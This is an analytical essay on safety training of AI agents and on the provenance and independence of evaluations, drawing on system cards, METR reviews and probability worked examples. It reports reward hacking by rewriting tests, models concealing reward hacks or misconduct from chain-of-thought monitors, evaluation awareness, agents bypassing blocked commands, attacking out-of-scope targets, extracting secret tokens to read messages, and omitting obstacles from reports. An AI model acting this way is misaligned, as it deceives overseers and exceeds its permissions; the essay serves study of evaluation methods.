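# Independence and Provenance of Evidence About Safety-Trained AI Agents

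## How AI agents are trained to be safe, and what is claimed about the result

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a code editor. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent sends emails, edits files and runs commands itself, and these actions may be impossible to undo. Companies that build agents, including OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore train them to act safely, for example by leaving alone data unrelated to the task, getting approval before a purchase, and ignoring hostile instructions hidden in web pages.

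Most of the published evidence on whether safety training works comes from the companies that do the training. Outsiders can test part of this evidence by running an agent and watching what it does. They can test much less of what the companies report about the training itself, which takes place on private computers with private data.

### From text prediction to tool use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with over 100 contributors, describes the stages in which developers build an agent. In pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. The base model contains a lot of information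 about the world and about code, but it continues text more readily than it follows instructions. Safety work can begin at this stage, because the developer chooses which data to include and which to filter out.

Developers next train the model on worked examples, each pairing an instruction with a good response to imitate. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning. For an agent, an example can be a whole trajectory, the full record of one run: the instructions, the model's reasoning, every tool call and every result. In *RUBAS*, a study of safety training for agents from Tsinghua University and Huawei, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) built a set of such examples by generating trajectories with a Google model and keeping those that a separate safety model passed.

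Examples show a model one good answer but not which of two passable answers is better, so developers also train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A second model can do the judging instead. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, a Microsoft Research paper on small agents, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) sample four trajectories for each task and have a language model compare them in pairs. A trajectory earns one point for each rival the judge ranks below it and half a point for each tie, for a total between 0 and 3.

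Their method already belongs partly to the last stage, agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts multi-step tasks and training adjusts it according to how well it did. The model works in a training environment, which consists of a task, its tools and a program that scores the attempt. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, contrasts this with fine-tuning, in which the model imitates trajectories from elsewhere instead of producing its own and receiving a reward for them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes this kind of training for the coding agent GPT-5-Codex, which worked on real programming tasks and learned to run tests repeatedly until they passed.

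The reward can be very simple. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a paper on artificial training environments, a completed task earns 1.0, a partly completed one 0.1 and anything else 0. A malformed tool call ends the attempt immediately with a score of −1. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for training on such scores, has the model attempt the same task several times (eight in the experiments of Loye and colleagues). Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

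In practice the stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between training and testing. They can work on safety at any stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model the company released that September, describes alignment work throughout training, including many varied examples of how to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave.

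During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints from the same training run can behave differently, so a test result applies primarily to the checkpoint tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a version of Astra that OpenAI describes as near-final and representative. That version may well be close enough to the final model, but that judgement is OpenAI's.

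### One score for two aims

If the only reward is for passing tests, an agent that passes them by deleting somebody's work gets full marks. The obvious remedy is a second term:

*R* = *T* + *w* × *S*

*T* is the task reward. *S* is the safety reward, the part of the score that depends on safe conduct rather than on finishing the task. The developer chooses the weight *w*, and this choice matters a good deal.

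Researchers have published more elaborate versions. Loye and colleagues score four things: which tools the agent used, what inputs it passed to them, whether its final response was safe, and whether it was helpful. Each score comes from a list of yes-or-no checks and runs from −1 to 1. The total is a weighted average, with weights between 0 and 3 that differ for harmful, ambiguous and harmless tasks. Agarwal and colleagues start with the judge's score of 0 to 3, add up to 2 points for correctly formatted output, and subtract a penalty for long-windedness.

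Companies disclose less, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one safety reward for a coding agent in some detail. OpenAI had observed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the run. It therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

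Suppose an agent has to repair a date parser that fails three tests. (The task and the numbers are invented; OpenAI's description of the method includes no reward figures.) The agent reads the code, runs the tests, finds the fault and edits the file. Meanwhile, the simulated user renames a function in the same file. The agent runs the tests again and they still fail, now because of the new name. Let *T* be 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be 1 if the user's edit survives and 0 otherwise. Here are four ways the trajectory might continue.

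| What the agent does next | *T* | *S* | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes the user's renaming and keeps its own repair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adapts its repair to the new name | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Stops and asks the user about the conflict | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Removes its repair and rewrites the tests so that they always pass | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

Adapting the repair scores higher than either undoing the user's edit or stopping to ask, for any positive weight *w*. But an agent will not always find that solution, and undoing the edit scores higher than asking when *w* is below 1 and lower when *w* is above 1. If these four attempts made up one training group with *w* at 0.5, the average score would be 1.125. Asking would fall 0.625 below the average and undoing the edit only 0.125 below, so training would discourage asking more strongly. If *w* is very large,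 an agent that does nothing gets nearly the full score, because it also preserves the user's edit.

The bottom row is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The parser is still broken, but the attempt scores the same as the honest repair at every weight, so training reinforces the two equally. On a harder task, where the model almost never manages the honest repair, an attempt that rewrites the tests might be the only one in the group with full marks, and the model would learn to rewrite tests more often. Raising *w* doesn't help, because *S* depends only on whether the user's edit survives. Somebody has to notice the trick and stop it, for instance by locking the test files or subtracting points for tampering. OpenAI states that Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise.

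A model can exploit a safety reward in the same way. Loye and colleagues saw a risk that their model would skip its reasoning as a shortcut to passing the safety checks, so they subtract 0.6 whenever the reasoning before the final response is empty, but penalties like this cover only the shortcuts that designers anticipate.

### Short conversations and long runs

Much of the safety training for language models was developed for chat, where a harmful request usually comes in one message and the model either helps or declines. There are several reasons to doubt that a model that behaves well in chat will keep doing so through hundreds of tool calls.

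Agarwal and colleagues argue that an agent can move from an innocent request to an unsafe operation through actions that each look plausible, so the harm may not be visible in any single step. The danger may also come from the environment rather than the user, as when a web page or file contains text disguised as an instruction (prompt injection). A model that has learned only to recognise harmful requests from users has had little training in handling either case.

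The training signal is also weaker in long runs, because a single score for the end state can miss unsafe steps along the way. For example, one agent may refuse an injected instruction at once, while another opens the sensitive page and gets as far as entering the password before refusing. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both can receive the same score, although the second agent behaved far worse. They therefore have their judge compare complete trajectories.

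An error rate too small to notice in a short test can matter a great deal in a long job. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something unsafe at each tool call, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe act is 0.4 per cent over four calls and about 26 per cent over 300. Real calls are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Published training runs can also be short. Loye and colleagues, for example, limit each training conversation to four turns. On very long jobs, the surrounding software may compress the earlier part of the record to make room, and a restriction that the user stated at the start could be left out of the summary.

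Still, these are only reasons for doubt. A model that has learned a general rule against destroying other people's work might follow it as reliably at the three-hundredth call as at the third, and OpenAI says it hopes to instil this kind of general judgement. Tests on long runs are needed to show whether it has succeeded. Chat tests are a poor substitute, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published conversational safety results for GPT-5.3-Codex and said it did not believe they reflected real-world risk for a model built for coding.

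### What an agent does, and why it does it

Consider two sentences about GPT-5.3-Codex:

- When a user edits the same files during a run, GPT-5.3-Codex leaves the user's changes in place in nearly all runs.
- GPT-5.3-Codex leaves those changes in place because OpenAI trained it with a simulated user and rewarded it for not reverting the edits.

The first is a behavioural claim that a given model does something at a given rate in a given setting. To support a claim about how often an agent preserves conflicting edits, for example, somebody has to set up a few hundred projects, have a person or a script make such edits while the agent works, and count how often they survive. Anyone with access to the model can do that. The count must come with a description of the setting, though, because the model's conduct may depend on the harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory.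 OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) leaves open how outsiders should test for misconduct, partly because nobody yet understands well how the choice of harness affects such tests. A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness. In that case the count is accurate only for tests.

The second sentence is a causal claim, which no number of such runs can establish. If the edits survive more often than they did with the previous model, the reason could be the simulated user, a better base model, or some other part of the training. It could also be the instructions OpenAI added to the Codex command-line program, which tell the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user. An outsider who can run the model without those instructions can rule them out. But isolating the effect of the simulated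 user would require training the model again without it but otherwise identically, then comparing the two models. Only someone with OpenAI's data, training environments and computers could do that.

Developers tend to report that a model behaves better and describe changes to its training in the same passage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and then mentions improvements ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Both statements may be true, but they do not show that the training changes caused the better behaviour, which a reader could easily assume. Tests in unfamiliar situations need the same care. OpenAI presents one test, which gives the agent an opportunity to break into a system outside its assigned task, as a check on whether the agent applies what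 it learned from being penalised for cheating. If the agent leaves the system alone, that is evidence of how it behaves, but it does not show that the penalty was the cause.

### Who produces the evidence

The evidence comes from four kinds of source, but the kind of source alone does not determine how independent a result is. Developers publish system cards, which report on a model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the model's conduct as an agent in coding and computer use. Government testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute here, are public bodies that run their own tests on companies' models, sometimes before release. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are separate from both government and the developers, but they often depend on a developer for access. OpenAI says that both have used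 its models' reasoning records in evaluations since GPT-5. Academics publish benchmarks and training experiments, often on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

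## What makes one piece of evidence independent of another

Two pieces of evidence about an agent are independent to the degree that they could not be wrong for the same reason. Whether they come from different organisations is only a rough guide to this. If an outside laboratory tests an agent on the developer's scenarios and scores it with the developer's grading model, a flaw in the scenarios or the grading model misleads both organisations in the same way. Two teams inside one company, however, could use such different methods that a mistake in one result would not affect the other. A reader therefore needs to know the provenance of each result: who designed, ran, scored, paid for and published the test, and which version of the model was tested.

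### Six questions about a test

Provenance is easier to judge if we ask separately who designed the test, who ran it, who supplied the model and chose the version, who graded the results, who paid, and who decided what to publish.

Whoever designs a test picks the situations in which an agent could misbehave, and so also settles where nobody will look. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post that the UK AI Security Institute wrote before it took that name in February 2025, counts the freedom to choose which risks to test among the sources of an outside evaluator's legitimacy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise want auditors to set their own criteria instead of validating an approach that the company has already picked. (Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from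 such a system, but the argument seems right whoever makes it.)

Running a test involves judgement, because the operator chooses the harness and the computing budget and decides what to do with runs that crash. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding tool, because a stripped-down interface can make a model look weaker than it is. That reason is fair, but evaluators who comply share software with the company whose claims they are checking. The UK institute has also used Codex to build a test harness.

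Before release, only the developer can supply the model and choose which checkpoint testers get. Anyone can test a released product, but they may not know exactly what they tested. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, points out that Anthropic's Claude comes in many versions and modes and also runs inside other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems it surveyed ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box, so two reports about "Claude" could concern different models.

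Grading an agent may mean reading a trajectory of several hundred steps, so testers often use another language model to do it. Two tests that use the same grading model share that model's blind spots, even if their scenarios are very different. The UK institute said it calibrated its automatic graders against scores from human experts, which guards against mistakes that the experts can recognise.

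Money and publication rights also matter, because they affect which results exist and which ones reach the reader. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that payment never depends on the result, and that the company reviews and approves what they publish. An assessor can work honestly under those terms, but someone reading a favourable assessment still has reason to ask whether there was also an unfavourable one.

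Suppose a university group runs a company's coding agent through 300 tasks and reports that it never deleted a file it should have left alone. The company wrote the tasks, picked the checkpoint, lent its grading model, paid for the computing and approved the paper. The result is third-party evidence only in the sense that outsiders ran the test. Now suppose the company's own staff run an academic group's benchmark on the released model and score it with a program the academics have published. Although most people would call this the company's evidence, for many purposes it is more independent than the university group's result, because the company did not design the benchmark or the scoring, and a sceptic can rerun the whole test.

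### First, second and third party

The usual terms for who made an assessment come from the inspection of ordinary goods. A first-party assessment comes from the maker. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tests an agent before buying it. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is neither maker nor customer.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop at the institute for human-centred AI. It quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, making the familiar complaint that in standard first-party testing "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Her objection concerns who designs the tests and who grades them, two of the six questions, so hiring outsiders to run the same tests would not address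 it.

An evaluator with a contract and a nondisclosure agreement is also hard to classify under this scheme. Developers call it a third party because it is separate from them and has no plans to buy the product. Some writers on auditing would call it a second party because of the contract, and reserve "third party" for people with no such tie. Brundage and colleagues use the broader sense of "third party" but share the concern about contracts. They write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Asking for the contract's terms seems more useful than arguing about the label.

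### Confirming an assessment, or testing the claim another way

A separate distinction concerns what the outsider actually does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, separates confirmation from what it calls robustness. In confirmation, the assessor examines the developer's own assessment and asks whether the developer carried it out properly and whether the conclusions follow. In a robustness assessment, the assessor tests the underlying claim by methods of its own choosing. (Outsiders can also simply lend a developer expertise or extra hands, which the Forum calls supplementation.)

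Different forms of confirmation catch different mistakes. An assessor who replicates a test may discover a bug in the original code or find that a small change of wording alters the result. In a methodology review, the assessor examines the design without running the test. This can reveal that the test measures general knowledge instead of the dangerous skill in question, but the Forum concedes that it cannot catch errors that emerge only when somebody runs the test. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the argument from the evidence to the conclusion, and may find circular reasoning or a failure to find trouble presented as proof that there is none. However, the documents under review describe how a company intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they do work.

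An exact replication of a bad test gives the same bad answer. If the developer's scenarios never put an agent in a position where deleting somebody's files would help it, an outsider who reruns them will also find that it deletes nothing. This is why the Forum says that confidence grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. The Forum also accepts that a developer's own staff may do such testing if they are sufficiently independent of the team whose work is in question. Their testing would have some independence in method but none in organisation. It would help catch things the team had overlooked, but would protect less against pressure from management to release a model on time.

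### What a second clean result is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent has some harmful disposition, such as a tendency to delete other people's files when they get in its way, and the developer tests for it. If the agent has the disposition, the test still comes out clean with probability 0.5, because the scenarios may fail to provoke it or the grader may overlook it. If the agent does not have it, the test comes out clean with probability 0.95, because of occasional false alarms.

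Imagine 1,000 agents like this one, of which 100 have the disposition. The table counts those that remain after each clean result.

| Evidence so far | Agents with the disposition | Agents without it | Chance of the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Developer's test clean | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Developer's test clean, and an independent outside test clean | 25 | 812 | 3.0% |
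| Developer's test clean, and an outside test with the same scenarios and grader clean | 45 | 838 | 5.1% |

The outside test in the last row, though run by a second organisation, mostly repeats the developer's mistakes. Once the developer's test has come out clean, the outside test also comes out clean with probability 0.9 if the disposition exists and 0.98 if it does not. This second clean result lowers the chance that the disposition exists by less than half a percentage point.

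In symbols, let *p* be the chance of the disposition before a test and *f* the probability of a false alarm. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the test raises an alarm if the disposition exists. After a clean result the chance of the disposition is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

In the example, the chance that remains after a clean result depends mostly on *d*, which is 0.5 for the developer's test. One clean result lowers the chance from 10 per cent to 5.5 per cent, but it would lower it to 1.2 per cent if *d* were 0.9 and only to 9.5 per cent if *d* were 0.1. Eliminating false alarms would only change the 5.5 per cent to 5.3.

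For an additional test, the relevant *d* is the chance of catching what the earlier test missed. This is 0.5 for the independent outside test and 0.1 for the test that shares the earlier test's scenarios and grader. It would take eight clean results from tests of the shared kind to match one from an independent test, even on the generous assumption that each new test caught a tenth of what all the previous ones had missed.

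Alarms need independent support as well. An alarm from the developer's test would raise the probability of the disposition from 10 to 53 per cent, and a second alarm from an independent outside test would raise it to 92 per cent. If the outside test used the same scenarios and grader as the developer's test, with the same overall error rates, its alarm would raise the probability only to 62 per cent, because a grader that misread an innocent action once will probably misread it again.

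Selective publication can remove nearly all the value of a result even when the tests are independent. Suppose a sponsor commissions five separate tests, each with the same error rates as the developer's, and publishes just one clean result if it gets any. A harmful agent would pass at least one test 97 per cent of the time. A reader who knew about the practice and saw only the published result should lower the estimated probability that the agent is harmful from 10 per cent to 9.7 per cent.

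Nobody knows *d* for most real tests of how agents behave, so the arithmetic is more useful for comparing kinds of evidence than for estimating risk. One way to estimate *d* is to plant a flaw and see whether the test finds it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) advises Anthropic to test its monitors on known real incidents and on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. Auditors found the planted flaws in trials Anthropic had run, but in the same review METR considered those flaws so broad, common and easy to trigger that the trials gave little evidence about subtle or rare ones, so a test's *d* may be high for one disposition and almost zero for another.

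Having a different organisation run the tests doesn't remove the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may put on the same good behaviour for developers, governments and academics. METR thought it possible that Claude Opus 4, the main subject of Anthropic's report, had learned during reinforcement learning to recognise tests without writing down that it recognised them. If so, independent tests would need to differ in how much they look like tests, which is hard to arrange.

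### Two reviews of developers' own evidence

In the two clearest published cases of outside review, the reviewers mostly judged evidence that the developer had produced. METR reviewed the Anthropic report, and METR and others reviewed the tests that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. METR (2025) described its part in the OpenAI review, and OpenAI described the whole review in the model card, its report on the model.

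| Question | Anthropic's sabotage risk report | OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the tests? | Mostly Anthropic | OpenAI, using some outside question sets and reviewers' suggestions |
| Who ran them? | Mostly Anthropic | Mostly OpenAI |
| Who supplied and chose the model version? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who judged the results? | Anthropic; METR then judged the argument | OpenAI; the reviewers judged the method |
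| Who paid the reviewers? | METR's review does not mention payment | METR's account does not mention payment; OpenAI offers it to all assessors, and some decline |
| Who controlled publication of the review? | METR, after Anthropic had checked it for confidential material | METR, with OpenAI's approval |

### METR and the sabotage risk report

Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's models of that summer to be very low but not negligible. They relied on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and it was unlikely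 to have dangerous goals that stayed consistent across interactions.

METR began work on 20 August 2025 and published on 28 October. It read the unredacted report, samples of data from Anthropic's earlier alignment tests, and a draft of a parallel review by an internal Anthropic team. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that no one had trained the model to hide a capability and that there was no known reason to think the model's written reasoning was misleading.

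Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which turned out to be wrong, or at least too confident. Such pressure matters because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model penalized for suspicious thoughts may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

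The review led to that correction, which no amount of outside testing would have produced, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the model rather than what the model did. But METR did not discover the fact itself. It asked a good question, and Anthropic investigated and gave an answer against its own interest. A company unwilling to investigate, or to disclose what it found, could have left the first answer in place.

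METR tried to check what Anthropic told it. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, and Anthropic put out a call for volunteers. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from its previous model to Opus 4, which helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability.

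In its review, METR also found weak inferences from existing evidence, which required no new data. Anthropic had penalised the reward hacks it caught during training, and METR worried that this might have taught the model to hack more discreetly. Anthropic's main reply was that mentions of reward hacking in the model's reasoning had declined at the same rate as the hacks in its code, whereas the mentions should have declined faster if the model had been learning concealment. METR did not see why one should expect that and called the evidence unconvincing, but rated the issue minor. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version, which followed Anthropic's revisions to its report, listed 9 and 3, some of them new.

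METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low. Its agreement adds some evidence from a separate source for the claim about unreliability, because METR had already used its own tasks to measure how long a software task Opus 4 could complete. On concealment and dangerous goals, METR "mostly agreed" but relied far more on Anthropic's evidence. If Anthropic's tests had never created the conditions in which Opus 4 would misbehave, METR could have criticised that gap in the testing but could not have seen the misbehaviour.

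In the invented example, a review like this changes the reader's estimate of *d*, the detection probability. A reader who assumed *d* was 0.5, and learns from the review that 0.3 is more accurate, should raise the chance of the disposition from 5.5 per cent to 7.6 per cent. A review that justified raising *d* to 0.7 would lower the chance to 3.4 per cent, nearly as low as a second independent test would. So a review can be very informative when readers cannot judge the quality of the original work. Once they know its quality, further favourable reviews of the same data add little. This applies to the internal Anthropic review, which also endorsed the report's conclusion, because it drew on the same evidence and METR had seen a draft of the review.

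METR has reviewed later Anthropic reports in a similar way. For the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

### The gpt-oss review

The gpt-oss tests concerned dangerous capabilities, but they matter here because of who did each part of the work. Anyone could retrain the model once OpenAI had published the weights, so the company wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI took the attacker's role, training one version with web browsing on tasks related to biological threats and another in a coding environment on hacking challenges. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then concluded that neither version reached "High", the level of capability at which the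 company's policy treats a model as a serious risk.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work instead of repeating it, reasoning that few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the equipment and skills to train at that scale. This is plausible. In general, the more a claim depends on expensive training, the more likely it is that outsiders can only check the developer's work.

The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from applying the method to a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. One of OpenAI's tests used SecureBio's virology questions, so SecureBio had relevant expertise but was also reviewing a method built partly on its own work.

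OpenAI set the scope. Recommendations had to be for better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities or for additional tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Within those limits, the review improved the tests. METR was particularly interested in ProtocolQA, in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, the exception being ProtocolQA, so a model's classification might depend on this one test. METR asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overstated what models could do, and OpenAI corrected the problems and reran all the models. It also added training data closer to the test, so that its hypothetical attacker would be better prepared.

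OpenAI's and METR's counts of the recommendations OpenAI adopted differ. METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. Across all reviewers, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent.

METR made an urgent request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides by a holistic process. It later said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. The reviewers could therefore examine how OpenAI measured the model, but could not check what results would have classified it as High. To that extent, the conclusion that gpt-oss-120b fell short of High depends on trusting OpenAI.

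METR's draft account compared the published paper with an earlier version when describing OpenAI's response on thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it regards unpublished drafts as confidential. METR complied and says its conclusions did not change. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but readers cannot make the comparison themselves.

A methodology review can also miss a failure of execution. If a fault in OpenAI's training run had left the retrained model weaker than a real attacker's, a sound description of the method would not have revealed it. Outsiders can still look for such a fault with gpt-oss because its weights are public. A group with enough computing power can do its own adversarial training with its own data and judge the result against thresholds it publishes. It would have to start from the released model, since OpenAI has kept its retrained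 versions private. Opus 4's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot retrain that model from its weights without Anthropic's help.

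## What is known only from the developers

Only a developer can observe its agents during training, in use inside the company, and with production safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal of what they see, but outsiders have checked little of it.

Most developers publish far less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents using public information up to the end of 2025, found agent-specific system cards for only 4 of them. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results, so these counts measure disclosure rather than the amount of testing.

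### Astra's conduct in OpenAI's tests

The system card for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests of whether an agent stays within its limits. OpenAI designed or adapted the tests, chose the model versions and ran the comparisons.

One test begins just after a second model, which reviews risky commands in Codex, has blocked a command. The agent fails if it retries something similar or exploits a gap in the reviewer's configuration. In another, the environment blocks the agent, for example with an access-denied error. A third uses the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and adds to the surrounding test system a second target that the agent should leave alone. OpenAI also built a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, and a set of office tasks in which vague instructions leave room for mistakes but there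 is always a safe way to proceed.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| Barrier in the environment | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| Planted hacking target | Mounting a substantial attack on it | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following its instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks, no confirmation policy | Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
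| Office tasks, with confirmation policy | Any misaligned outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The first three rows are for the models' highest reasoning setting. OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after Astra had finished training, so Astra cannot have learned the answers in advance. OpenAI devised the planted-target test after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation that used the same kind of problem. OpenAI says it did not make training environments to target this test.

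The confirmation policy in the last row is a set of instructions, given to users by default, about when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. With the policy in place, Astra's advantage over Sol shrinks from more than fivefold to less than threefold, because the instructions help Sol a great deal and Astra very little. Either comparison would be accurate, so a company with a commercial interest could report whichever one favored its product.

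No failures in 300 runs would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent, and that figure applies only to the situation tested. OpenAI warns that a zero on the planted-target test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its task in a different simulated hacking scenario.

Improvement has not continued on every measure. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog review of the system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, and it showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested.

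### Replaying employees' tasks

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks. For each task, it removed the final turn of the conversation and had Sol and Astra each produce a new one. A language model simulated the tools and could run code in a rebuilt copy of the workspace. OpenAI's monitor, another language model, then rated each result's severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

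Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063 per cent of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135 per cent). In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials.

This design is better than most because both models faced the same real work, and a gap of 34 to 73 is unlikely to be chance. The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real trajectory out of a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of trajectories, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI looked separately at tasks where neither model showed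 such awareness and found a similar gap, with 57 per cent fewer severe flags for Astra. That check cannot catch awareness that does not appear in a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI also reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Some of the fall in flags could therefore have happened because the monitor could see less of the misconduct.

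Suppose, to take invented rates, that the monitor catches 80 per cent of Sol's severe acts and 60 per cent of Astra's, with no false alarms. The flags would then imply about 91 severe acts by Sol and 57 by Astra, a fall of 38 per cent instead of the 53 per cent fall in flags. The two models would have behaved equally badly only if the monitor caught about 37 per cent of Astra's severe acts. So the improvement is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. Outsiders cannot repeat the replay to check, because the tasks are OpenAI's private work.

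### Claude at work inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports on real internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily itself and offered to a small set of customers. The model occasionally ignored instructions or common sense to get round technical obstacles. In fewer than 0.0002 per cent of completions, it was dishonest about doing so or tried to make its actions harder to notice. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

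A completion is a single output, and an agent produces many of them in one job. At a rate of 0.0002 per cent per completion, about one in 1,700 jobs of 300 completions each would contain such an episode, if the completions were independent. That is still rare, but less reassuring for a company that runs agents all day.

The figure also depends on what the monitoring system detects. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, reads a large share of internal agent traffic and flags suspicious outputs. A second stage discards about 95 per cent of the flags from one of the two monitors, and a researcher sees around 30 summaries a week. Anthropic selected seven real transcripts for reckless behaviour or security risk, and the current version of that monitor flagged five of them. When staff added five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to defeat the safeguards) to a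 day's traffic, the second stage forwarded four.

The monitor also missed real cases. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. The monitor's first stage flagged both incidents, but its second stage did not pass them on. The true rate of concealment is therefore probably somewhat higher than the measured rate. It is hard to say how much higher, because a monitor would tend to miss successful concealment.

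Some of the newest results are unflattering. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards that protect the released product. Of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. An outsider can send malicious requests to the released product, but only someone who can switch the safeguards off can determine whether a refusal came from the safeguards or the model.

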